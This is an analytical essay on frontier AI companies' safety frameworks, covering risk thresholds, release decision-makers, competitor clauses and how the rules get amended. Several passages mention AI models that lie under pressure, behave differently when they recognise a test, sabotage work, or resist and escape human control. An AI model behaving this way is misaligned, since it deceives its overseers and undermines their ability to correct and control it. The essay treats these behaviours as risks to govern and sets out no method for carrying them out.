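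Collman and colleagues regard this as a failure of basic risk management. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much remaining risk the company would accept, or included a plan for quantifying its estimates. They write that NASA, by contrast, frequently publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would consider halting. They add that mature industries assume they have probably missed something. The petroleum industry, for instance, investigates accidents and near misses partly to document risks it had not expected.

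Collman and colleagues don't insist that the figures appear in the framework itself, since a company should keep updating them. They want each framework to refer to a process that produces estimates for both known and unknown dangers, before and after safeguards. Critics would dispute the estimates, but Collman and colleagues consider this much of the reason to publish them, because others can correct a published guess.

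All five companies have since replaced the reviewed versions of their frameworks, and part of the criticism is out of date. xAI now commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each risk it identifies. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. But neither framework gives a probability at which the company would stop, so the central complaint still applies to both.

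### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Companies that struggle to tell what their models can do may be unable to give a credible probability of catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a level, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But a pass doesn't show that the risk is high, since someone with a knowledgeable assistant may still fail at the practical work. Anthropic therefore supported an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful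 models are available by the time they finish.

With a fixed pass mark on the quick tests, Anthropic's models would have unambiguously crossed the threshold, but this would have shown mainly that the tests had become too easy for them. The company had stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024 for a similar reason, arguing that they might miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required.

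Ambiguity matters less if the framework specifies what happens in doubtful cases. The 2024 policy required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold, so doubtful cases called for stronger safeguards. The company applied such safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure. In version 3.4, the rule for automated research seems to work the other way round. Anthropic considers that threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds, so a similarly ambiguous model would presumably be treated as below it.

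Google DeepMind has used more cautious wording for models that might resist human control. A model reaches the relevant level if the company "cannot rule out" that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine that control. Collman and colleagues object that ruling this out could require anything from a particular level of confidence to no chance at all, and that the company could easily clarify which it means. A cautious rule still needs a standard of proof, because nobody can rule out a danger with complete certainty.

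Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to require safeguards too. Its main regret was that ambiguous results made this case weak. Collman and colleagues propose that companies express their uncertainty by publishing a wide range of estimates. That would be more honest than giving no estimate, but a range from negligible to catastrophic would not settle whether to release a model.

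### What the MASK limit measured

xAI's limit on dishonesty met all four requirements for a checkable threshold. MASK is a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The pass mark was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, and the limit applied when xAI deployed a system.

The week after publishing its framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. AI Lab Watch, an outside observer, pointed out that the model card, which reports test results, gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above xAI's limit. xAI didn't directly acknowledge exceeding the limit. It argued that the result was not currently a serious concern because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and few people would use it as a general assistant.

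Because the limit was a number, anyone could see that xAI had released a model above it, without access to internal records or having to interpret "acceptable". Under the June 2026 wording, xAI could give the same two reasons, conclude that the risks were acceptable, and comply with its framework.

It is much less clear that the number measured anything important. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. A model that repeats a falsehood under pressure would not necessarily escape human control, and one that planned to escape might answer the MASK questions honestly. xAI itself warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The pass mark was also very lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. The framework gave no reason for setting it at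 one half.

xAI's limit for biology and chemistry had almost the opposite weakness. How often a model answers restricted questions has an obvious bearing on whether it helps people make weapons, and xAI developed the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. But the benchmark was internal, so outsiders could not repeat the test. The result would also depend on how hard the testers tried to get around the model's safeguards, which the limit did not specify.

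A company could keep the main advantage of the MASK limit without treating it as a measure of catastrophe. It could use the limit as a warning, and release a model that exceeds it only if it published its reasons. xAI did something like this with Grok Code Fast 1, giving its reasons in public so that readers could judge them. The June 2026 framework commits xAI to documenting the results of its risk assessments, but outsiders couldn't judge a document that stays inside the company.

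## Who makes the final decision

When a framework leaves room for judgment, much depends on who makes the decision. If a new model scores well on a test of hacking ability, for example, the company has to decide before release whether the model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether to accept the remaining risk.

Judging thresholds, judging safeguards and accepting the remaining risk are separate kinds of discretion that call for different knowledge. People who design and run tests are well placed to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Judging safeguards takes both technical skill and a view on how much protection is enough. Accepting the remaining risk is mostly not technical, because it means weighing the benefits of a release against possible harm to people who had no say in it.

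### One decision at OpenAI

OpenAI describes its procedure in the most detail. Before release, it runs automated tests on every model the Preparedness Framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to signal that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.

The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower research such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. Scores alone don't decide the outcome, because the group also applies "holistic judgment" to the rest of the evidence, which lets it correct for a test that scores the model too high or too low.

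If the model has crossed the threshold, the group receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can then ask for more evidence or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants the group to "strive" for recommendations that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks.

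The advisory group (SAG) sends every recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can approve or reject it, and makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Leadership can also act without a recommendation, under an override clause meant to ensure that the group cannot "filibuster": "OpenAI Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation".

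The permission is much broader than the word "filibuster" suggests. The word implies a rule to stop the group from blocking a release by never finishing its review, but leadership can go ahead without showing that the group is stalling, waiting a set number of days, or recording its reasons. A deadline for the group's advice would have kept the group from stalling a release without letting leadership skip the advice altogether.

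The group also depends on the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership could replace a member who kept recommending delay by not renewing the appointment.

The board of directors oversees OpenAI's leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and "where necessary" the board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course. This is the strongest check in the procedure, but OpenAI doesn't need the board's approval before a release. Reversing a release works fairly well for a model on OpenAI's own servers, because the company can withdraw it. It would achieve little if OpenAI had published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it.

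OpenAI's framework doesn't make clear whether the chief executive would breach it by releasing a model with High capability after the advisory group found that the model lacked the safeguards it "must have" before deployment. A critic could call the release a breach because the group responsible for assessing the safeguards had found them inadequate. OpenAI could answer that leadership makes all final decisions, including this one. Both readings seem reasonable.

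OpenAI promises to record the advisory group's reasoning, but does not promise to record leadership's reasoning. For major releases it publishes "our reasoning for the deployment decision", but it could do so without revealing whether the group had objected. Employees may request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information.

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework adds a commitment to document why OpenAI considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. The framework doesn't name the person who accepts the risk. For details of how OpenAI governs deployment, it refers readers to the 2025 procedure, which includes the override clause.

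### Anthropic's two officers

Anthropic bases the decision on its periodic Risk Report. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in-house experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

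The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, approves decisions under it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic addresses part of this conflict of interest by letting staff complain to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

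The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if a major reason for going ahead is that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Requiring their approval in this case is sensible, because a company eager to release a model would find that argument tempting. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played "a major role".

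Anthropic has changed the balance between these bodies several times. Until October 2024, the board approved evaluations in advance. Anthropic ended this practice because its most accurate tests changed too often. In April 2026, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it reduced the group guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

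A recent case shows how much discretion over thresholds can matter. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic reported that its AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. A factor of two is the level that counts towards its threshold for automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

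Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15. METR still agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Because people can agree about how dangerous a model is but disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold, a company has good reason to record the two judgments separately.

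### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

While Anthropic was defining the Trust's powers more closely, Google DeepMind made its decision-makers harder to identify. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, named three councils that might approve the company's response when a model neared a threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. The company has since replaced these names with an "appropriate governance function".

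The older wording named the councils only as examples, so it never guaranteed that a particular one would decide. But an employee or journalist could have asked whether the AGI Safety Council had met and what it had concluded, which they can't ask about an unnamed function. Google may have had an innocent reason for the change, since large companies reorganise often and a list of committees soon goes out of date. It could have avoided that problem by describing the decision-maker's rank or role.

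Microsoft's February 2025 framework gave the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Staff had to send them a recommendation arguing, among other things, that the model's benefits outweighed any remaining risk. This put the case for accepting the risk in writing, though the executives' own reasons could still go unrecorded.

The table compares the three companies whose frameworks divide these decisions most differently.

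| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Safety Advisory Group, subject to leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the Risk Report | No named person or body |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides | The same two officers | "Appropriate governance function" |
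| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Chief executive or delegate | The same two officers, plus board and Trust in some cases | "Appropriate governance function" |

### The case for executive authority

One good reason for companies to give an executive the final decision is speed. OpenAI has a fast track for cases in which a severe risk develops rapidly, and a chief executive can act on such a warning before a committee could meet. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause even when its policy didn't require it.

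The need for speed is a much better reason to let one person stop a release than to let one person approve it. A dangerous model can do harm within hours, whereas waiting another week for an advisory group usually loses only money and some of the model's benefits. A company could let its chief executive halt a release alone but require the advisory group's agreement to go ahead. OpenAI's override clause doesn't distinguish between stopping a release and approving one.

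The other reason is that having one person decide makes responsibility clear. If a committee approves a model that later causes a disaster, each member can blame the others. When a chief executive decides, the board knows whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss. This argument supports OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements more than Google DeepMind's, because outsiders can't tell whom to hold responsible when the function that decides is unnamed.

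The main objection is that the person deciding has a commercial stake. A chief executive is responsible for revenue as well as safety, and the company bears the cost of a delay, while outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies in effect that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. That is some evidence of restraint, but Amodei also calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", and a framework has to work under executives who feel that pressure more strongly.

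A commercial stake probably most distorts the decision about whether to accept the remaining risk, because technical facts constrain that decision the least. It can also distort the other decisions. An executive who wants to release a model doesn't have to accept a high risk openly if the company can conclude that the model never crossed the threshold. Making the advisory group's finding on thresholds binding would prevent this and still leave the final trade-off to the executive.

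### When outsiders have to be involved

Outside reviewers could correct for the commercial stake, but the frameworks seldom require them. OpenAI promises outside testing only when it judges that a release warrants it, and the advisory group "may opt" for independent expert opinion. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI "may solicit" such input. There is a firmer requirement for regular third-party security audits of models with High capability, but these audits don't cover the decision to release.

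Anthropic requires an outside reviewer to examine a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the report's conclusions. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds.

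The November determination exposes a problem with the first condition. Anthropic based it on expected models and the overall pace of progress, and Zinner notes that the company didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. But the review requirement applies to reports that cover a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold but doesn't yet have a model that requires outside review.

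The terms of a compulsory review are fairly strong. Reviewers need relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They see the report with only legally necessary redactions. They must protect confidential information, but otherwise "will not be restricted in what they can publish". But they cannot block a release, and they normally receive the report after the two officers have approved it.

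Anthropic has sought more review than its policy requires, and the terms have varied. It could veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers one section of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much greater access to the company's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

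These reviews can lead to disagreement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Without such reviews, readers would have to rely mainly on the company's own account. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also identifies this weakness in the Risk Reports. Even when a review goes against Anthropic, the policy doesn't require the company to change its decision or answer the reviewer.

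Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could confirm that both officers had approved a Risk Report, but wouldn't assess whether they should have approved it.

Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic has worked with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei describes this as a voluntary step and wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, testing and auditing across the industry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't include the arrangement, so the company could end it without revising the policy.

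## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

Some companies' frameworks also include competitor clauses, which let the company's safeguards or thresholds depend on what other developers do.

Companies justify these clauses by citing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what the world already faces. Suppose anyone can download a model that gives good advice on making a nerve agent. A second model with the same ability has a high absolute risk because somebody could use it to kill people, but its marginal risk may be low because the same person could have used the first model.

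### The four clauses

**OpenAI.** The most explicit clause is in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI considers what it would do if another company developed or released a system with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards". It writes that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area, on four conditions:

- OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that the other company has done this.
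- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to validate this.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's clause is a little narrower, because the rival must also have skimped on safeguards and OpenAI would have to keep some of its own. It is also broader, because the rival need only have developed the system, not released it. If OpenAI adjusts its requirements, the change seems to apply to all its later models in the same capability area, and OpenAI doesn't promise to reverse it if the rival improves. Because the clause covers Critical models, a rival's carelessness could in principle lead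 OpenAI to lower the standard it must specify before resuming halted development.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without meeting the four conditions or any other special conditions. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of other companies' safeguards.

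Both provisions are still in force, though OpenAI's planned rewrite could change them. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework has no competitor clause.

**Google DeepMind.** In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind listed other companies' public models among the things to consider when deciding whether a misuse risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and "have few mitigations", it reasoned, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It did not require itself to confirm or announce anything. It could also consider its security adequate if it matched the protection of similar models, whereas OpenAI has to exceed its rival's protection.

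Google DeepMind kept this wording almost unchanged in version 3.1, and now also applies it to a new, lower set of thresholds for significant but less than severe harm. Version 3.0 introduced the criteria for accepting a risk with "if, for example", which left room for unlisted grounds, but version 3.1 uses only "if".

Meta's first framework (2025) defined its top threshold in a way that depended on competitors' models. It classed a model as Critical only if the model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a route to catastrophe that Meta had identified. Meta explained that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A Meta model was therefore not Critical if a competitor's model could enable the same scenario, and Meta attached no conditions to this exclusion.

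Read literally, the definitions left such a model without any category, because the next level down, High, covered models that gave significant help but did not enable any threat scenario. Meta would presumably have classified the model as High and not released it. But Meta studied how much a model helps by comparing its users with people who had "existing AI models", so a competitor's release could also make that help look smaller.

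Meta removed most of this dependence in 2026. The main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which several models can do at once. "Uniquely enable" remains in one part of the definition of Critical, but it matters little for release because Meta must reduce the risk of a High model to the same level before deploying it. The framework also used to exclude harms that people could already cause with existing tools, so a competitor's release could have removed a whole category of harm from it. Meta now judges whether a danger is new enough to cover by what people could do without general-purpose AI. In the same revision, however, it weakened its response to Critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

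Anthropic put its clause in a footnote to version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024. Under the clause, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

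Anthropic now describes its earlier policy as limiting absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which overlooks the footnote. The current policy, version 3.4, applies the same reasoning much more widely. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to a high industry-wide risk. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Trust must also approve.

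These conditions govern disclosure and approval. They don't limit how much risk Anthropic may add, nor do they require its safeguards to be better than a rival's. However, Anthropic intends to maintain or improve its present protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what competitors do.

### Where marginal risk is a good measure

For misuse, the marginal-risk argument is sound if attackers can easily switch to another model that is about as useful to them. If that model's weights are published, attackers will always have access to it, because nobody can recall every copy. If its developer serves it online, the developer may later improve its filters, and a company that had relaxed its own safeguards because the old filters were weak would then be adding more risk than it had estimated.

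The argument is much weaker for loss of control. An AI system that escapes human oversight is no less dangerous because a competitor's system might do so too. Google DeepMind's criteria reflect this difference. The company lists other public models as a consideration for deployments with a risk of misuse, but not for those where the danger comes from automated AI research or a model's own harmful goals. OpenAI's clause covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement without making this distinction.

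It also matters at what stage a company compares its model with competitors' models. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline like these, a capable enough model crosses the threshold even if competitors' models already have, so the company still has to assess it and justify releasing it. Meta's 2025 baseline shifted with what was available on the market, so a competitor's careless release could keep a Meta model out of the top category.

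### What an outsider could check

| Company | Condition | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation that a rival lacks comparable safeguards | Partly, if the rival's model is public |
| OpenAI | No meaningful rise in overall risk | No |
| OpenAI | Public acknowledgement | Yes, but an omission is hard to detect |
| OpenAI | More protection than the rival | Partly, by attacking both models |
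| Google DeepMind | Security at least equal to that of similar models, if this is its reason for accepting the security | Hardly at all |
| Meta, 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Acknowledgement of the overall risk | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Investment in the case for US regulation | Partly, where the work is public |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Published comparison with competitors and account of its advocacy | Yes, apart from redactions |
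| Anthropic, 2026 | Approval by the board and the Trust | Mostly through the yearly compliance review |

Public acknowledgement is the easiest of OpenAI's conditions to check, but OpenAI doesn't specify when it must acknowledge an adjustment or in how much detail. If OpenAI has announced nothing, it could have made no adjustment or made one in secret.

Outsiders could test the claim of better protection by trying the same attacks on both companies' models. This would work for filters and refusals, but to judge security against theft, outsiders would need the information that OpenAI promises to share. The condition about overall risk is the most important and the hardest to check. OpenAI assesses the risk itself, gives no measure of "meaningfully", and doesn't promise to publish its estimate.

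Google DeepMind's reasoning about marginal risk depends on whether a similar public model has weak safeguards. Outsiders can check that, but they can't see whether it changed the decision. A company could release a model with mediocre safeguards because a competitor's were even weaker, and its framework wouldn't require it to disclose that reason.

### How small increases add up

Each release can look harmless under a marginal test even when the total risk grows a great deal. Suppose the models already on the market create a risk of severe harm scored at 100, and every company may release a model that raises the existing risk by up to 5%.

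The first release raises the risk from 100 to 105. The second may add 5% of 105, which brings the total to about 110. After ten releases the total is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, and after twenty it is about 265, although no company has broken the rule. The permitted increase also grows, from 5 points for the first release to about 12.6 for the twentieth.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk would stop this only under some readings. If 5% counts as a meaningful increase, the condition blocks OpenAI's first adjustment. If it doesn't, the result depends on where the increase is measured from. Every release passes if the starting point is just before that release, because the increase is then always 5%. But if the starting point is before the first release, the increase reaches 10% after two releases and 63% after ten, which seems meaningful. The wording better fits a starting point just before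 each release, because OpenAI has to assess what "doing so", meaning the adjustment itself, would add. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by limiting the total increase since a fixed date.

The requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival would limit how far its safeguards could fall. Suppose a careless company's filters block 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 95%. OpenAI could weaken its filters, but they would still have to block more than 60%. If every other company followed the same rule, none would have weaker safeguards than the careless one. But the rule doesn't limit the number of releases, and each new model gives an attacker another system to try after the others have blocked a request.

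The remaining two conditions would restrain OpenAI less. It would have to confirm a careless release only once and could then keep citing it. Public acknowledgements would let outsiders count OpenAI's adjustments and object to the trend, unless the increases came through the advisory group's ordinary assessments, which OpenAI doesn't have to announce.

### The collective-action argument

The main argument for competitor clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little, or even do harm, if others don't join in. Anthropic, which makes this argument at most length, writes that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely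 enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind similarly considers its recommended security levels "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

This is a serious argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but it holds only if the good the company does by staying at the frontier outweighs the danger from its own models. The company makes that comparison itself. Most developers probably think they are among the more careful ones, so they could all decide to continue.

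How much a developer would lose by pausing is also uncertain. OpenAI remained one of the leading developers after it paused work on Astra in August 2026, but a long pause covering all its models could well turn out differently.

The argument is weaker still as a reason to relax ordinary safeguards. A company can refuse to help with nerve agents and still compete at the frontier, so refusing less often would do little for its safety research. The argument is stronger for burdensome security measures. Google DeepMind warns that its highest recommended level may have "substantial innovation costs", and a company that adopted that level alone could fall behind. OpenAI's clause covers both light and burdensome safeguards.

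Critics can reply that competitor clauses remove the reason for any company to keep a safeguard that another has dropped. A company that keeps one shows regulators and customers that the safeguard is commercially practical. If it then drops the safeguard too, the careless company no longer looks unusual. And if every company has such a clause, a single careless release can allow them all to weaken their safeguards. The developers with the weakest protections would then influence everyone's safeguards as well as the pace of development.

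In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticises OpenAI for some practices that other companies share, noting that "Reality does not grade on a curve." The same objection applies to judging a model by its marginal risk, because people harmed by the model are no better off if a competitor's model was equally dangerous.

OpenAI says it would stay more protective than its rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." This would prevent the worst outcome, but OpenAI could still lower its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level.

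Defenders could also argue that conditional promises sometimes sustain cooperation. Countries sign arms treaties that let them withdraw if others cheat, and this discourages cheating because each side wants the other to stay restrained. But a country has good reason to fear its neighbour's weapons, while a careless AI company loses little when OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, except perhaps some customers who had chosen the careless company because its model refused less. A promise to be strict when others are strict gives competitors a better reason to cooperate, and Anthropic's current policy includes some terms of this kind.

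A company that accepts the collective-action argument could still write a much narrower clause than OpenAI's. It could limit the clause to pauses and to security measures so expensive that the company would lose its competitive position, and promise to restore its own standard once the competitor improved.

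## Commitments the company can rewrite

A company can loosen any commitment in its framework, even one with a firm verb and a clear threshold, by publishing a new version. The value of a commitment therefore depends partly on who can change it, how much notice they must give, and whether the change can apply to a decision the company is about to make.

### How companies amend their frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have both called their frameworks living documents. Some revision is necessary. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, but they now browse the web and run code. However, "living document" means only that the text may change, whether the company is replacing an outdated test or removing a central promise.

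Under the amendment clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two officers decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so they propose changes to the rules for their own decisions. The board can refuse a change, but the Trust only has to be consulted.

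Anthropic must publish a new version of its framework "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a changelog. It could therefore publish a weaker rule and release a model under it on the same day. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to explain the changes, although the changelog usually gives some reasons. California law separately requires a justification for material changes but allows thirty days to publish it.

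Anthropic has twice changed a rule shortly before applying it. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. On July 8, 2026, it revised its threshold for automated AI research. METR's review of the August Risk Report covered the models Anthropic had one week after that revision.

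Anthropic explained both changes. It argued in 2025 that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its filters. The 2026 revision excluded periods of steady or slowing progress, which probably didn't affect the August verdict because Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also listed the new threshold among the changes to its policy. Outsiders still have to trust that the approaching decisions didn't influence the new wording.

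The table compares how three companies have handled revisions, according to Zhu.

| Company | What it publishes about a revision | Edits without a new version number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A changelog or announcement, and marked-up copies of most versions since 2.2 | Two, neither of which altered a commitment |
| Meta | An itemised changelog inside the framework | One, which altered two commitments |
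| xAI | No account of any of its four revisions | One, which altered no commitment |

In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with a narrower one, without changing the version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but the replacement covered only models that exceed existing capabilities. Two people could therefore have cited version 1.1 correctly and disagreed about whether it applied to the same model.

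OpenAI has announced that it is rewriting its framework, but the announcement doesn't include the new text. Readers therefore know not to rely too heavily on the current version, but they can't object to particular changes until they see them.

### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's pause commitment shows how much a company can change a promise through successive revisions. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for the corresponding AI Safety Level (ASL). Each higher level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined.

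The promise had an exception from the start. GovAI notes that Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for imminent global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. This exception was much narrower than the competitor clause Anthropic added in 2024.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced the general promise with a procedure. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to provide "the same level of assurance" but could be "faster or simpler to implement". The public lost little protection if the interim measures were equivalent, but the two officers judged whether they were. It is easier to convince oneself that measures are equivalent than to claim that a company has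 paused when it hasn't.

The changelog described version 2.0 as more flexible while "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. This fairly summarized the policy's stated aim, but the changelog did not mention that version 2.0 had dropped the general promise to pause scaling.

In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. The change made future pauses less likely, because Anthropic would not have to pause for missing a standard it had not yet written.

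Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept a firm commitment to pause training in one case, where Anthropic already had a model that required ASL-3 security but hadn't yet achieved that security. Anthropic would compare any new model with the existing one during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" and shown that it was sufficient. It also promised to warn people inside the company that such pauses might happen.

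This was narrower than the 2023 promise because it applied only to security, but it was otherwise better drafted, with a defined comparison, a single action and a clear end. Version 2.2 also called the whole policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 that month, so the public never learned whether the company would have kept its promise to pause.

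### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the training pause and the description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy. At its centre is a table that sets out, for each dangerous capability, what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is a condensed form of the table in version 3.4:

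| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | A similar argument covering well-resourced attackers |
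| AI that could sabotage important work | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the AI won't make a later catastrophe substantially more likely through sabotage |
| Automated AI research | Security projects, activity logs, alignment tests, better red-teaming and reviewed reports | A strong argument that states, insiders and the AI itself won't cause catastrophe |

Anthropic's own plans mostly list things it will do, while the recommendations describe how safe the result should be. If the plans are good enough, carrying them out will achieve that level of safety. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage. It states no such expectation for novel weapons, and for automated research it writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

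Anthropic's commitments have weakened most clearly on security. Its industry recommendations for novel weapons and automated research would probably require roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting models against theft by states. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to present this level as its own commitment and now only recommends it to the industry. Anthropic still commits to the ASL-3 security it already has.

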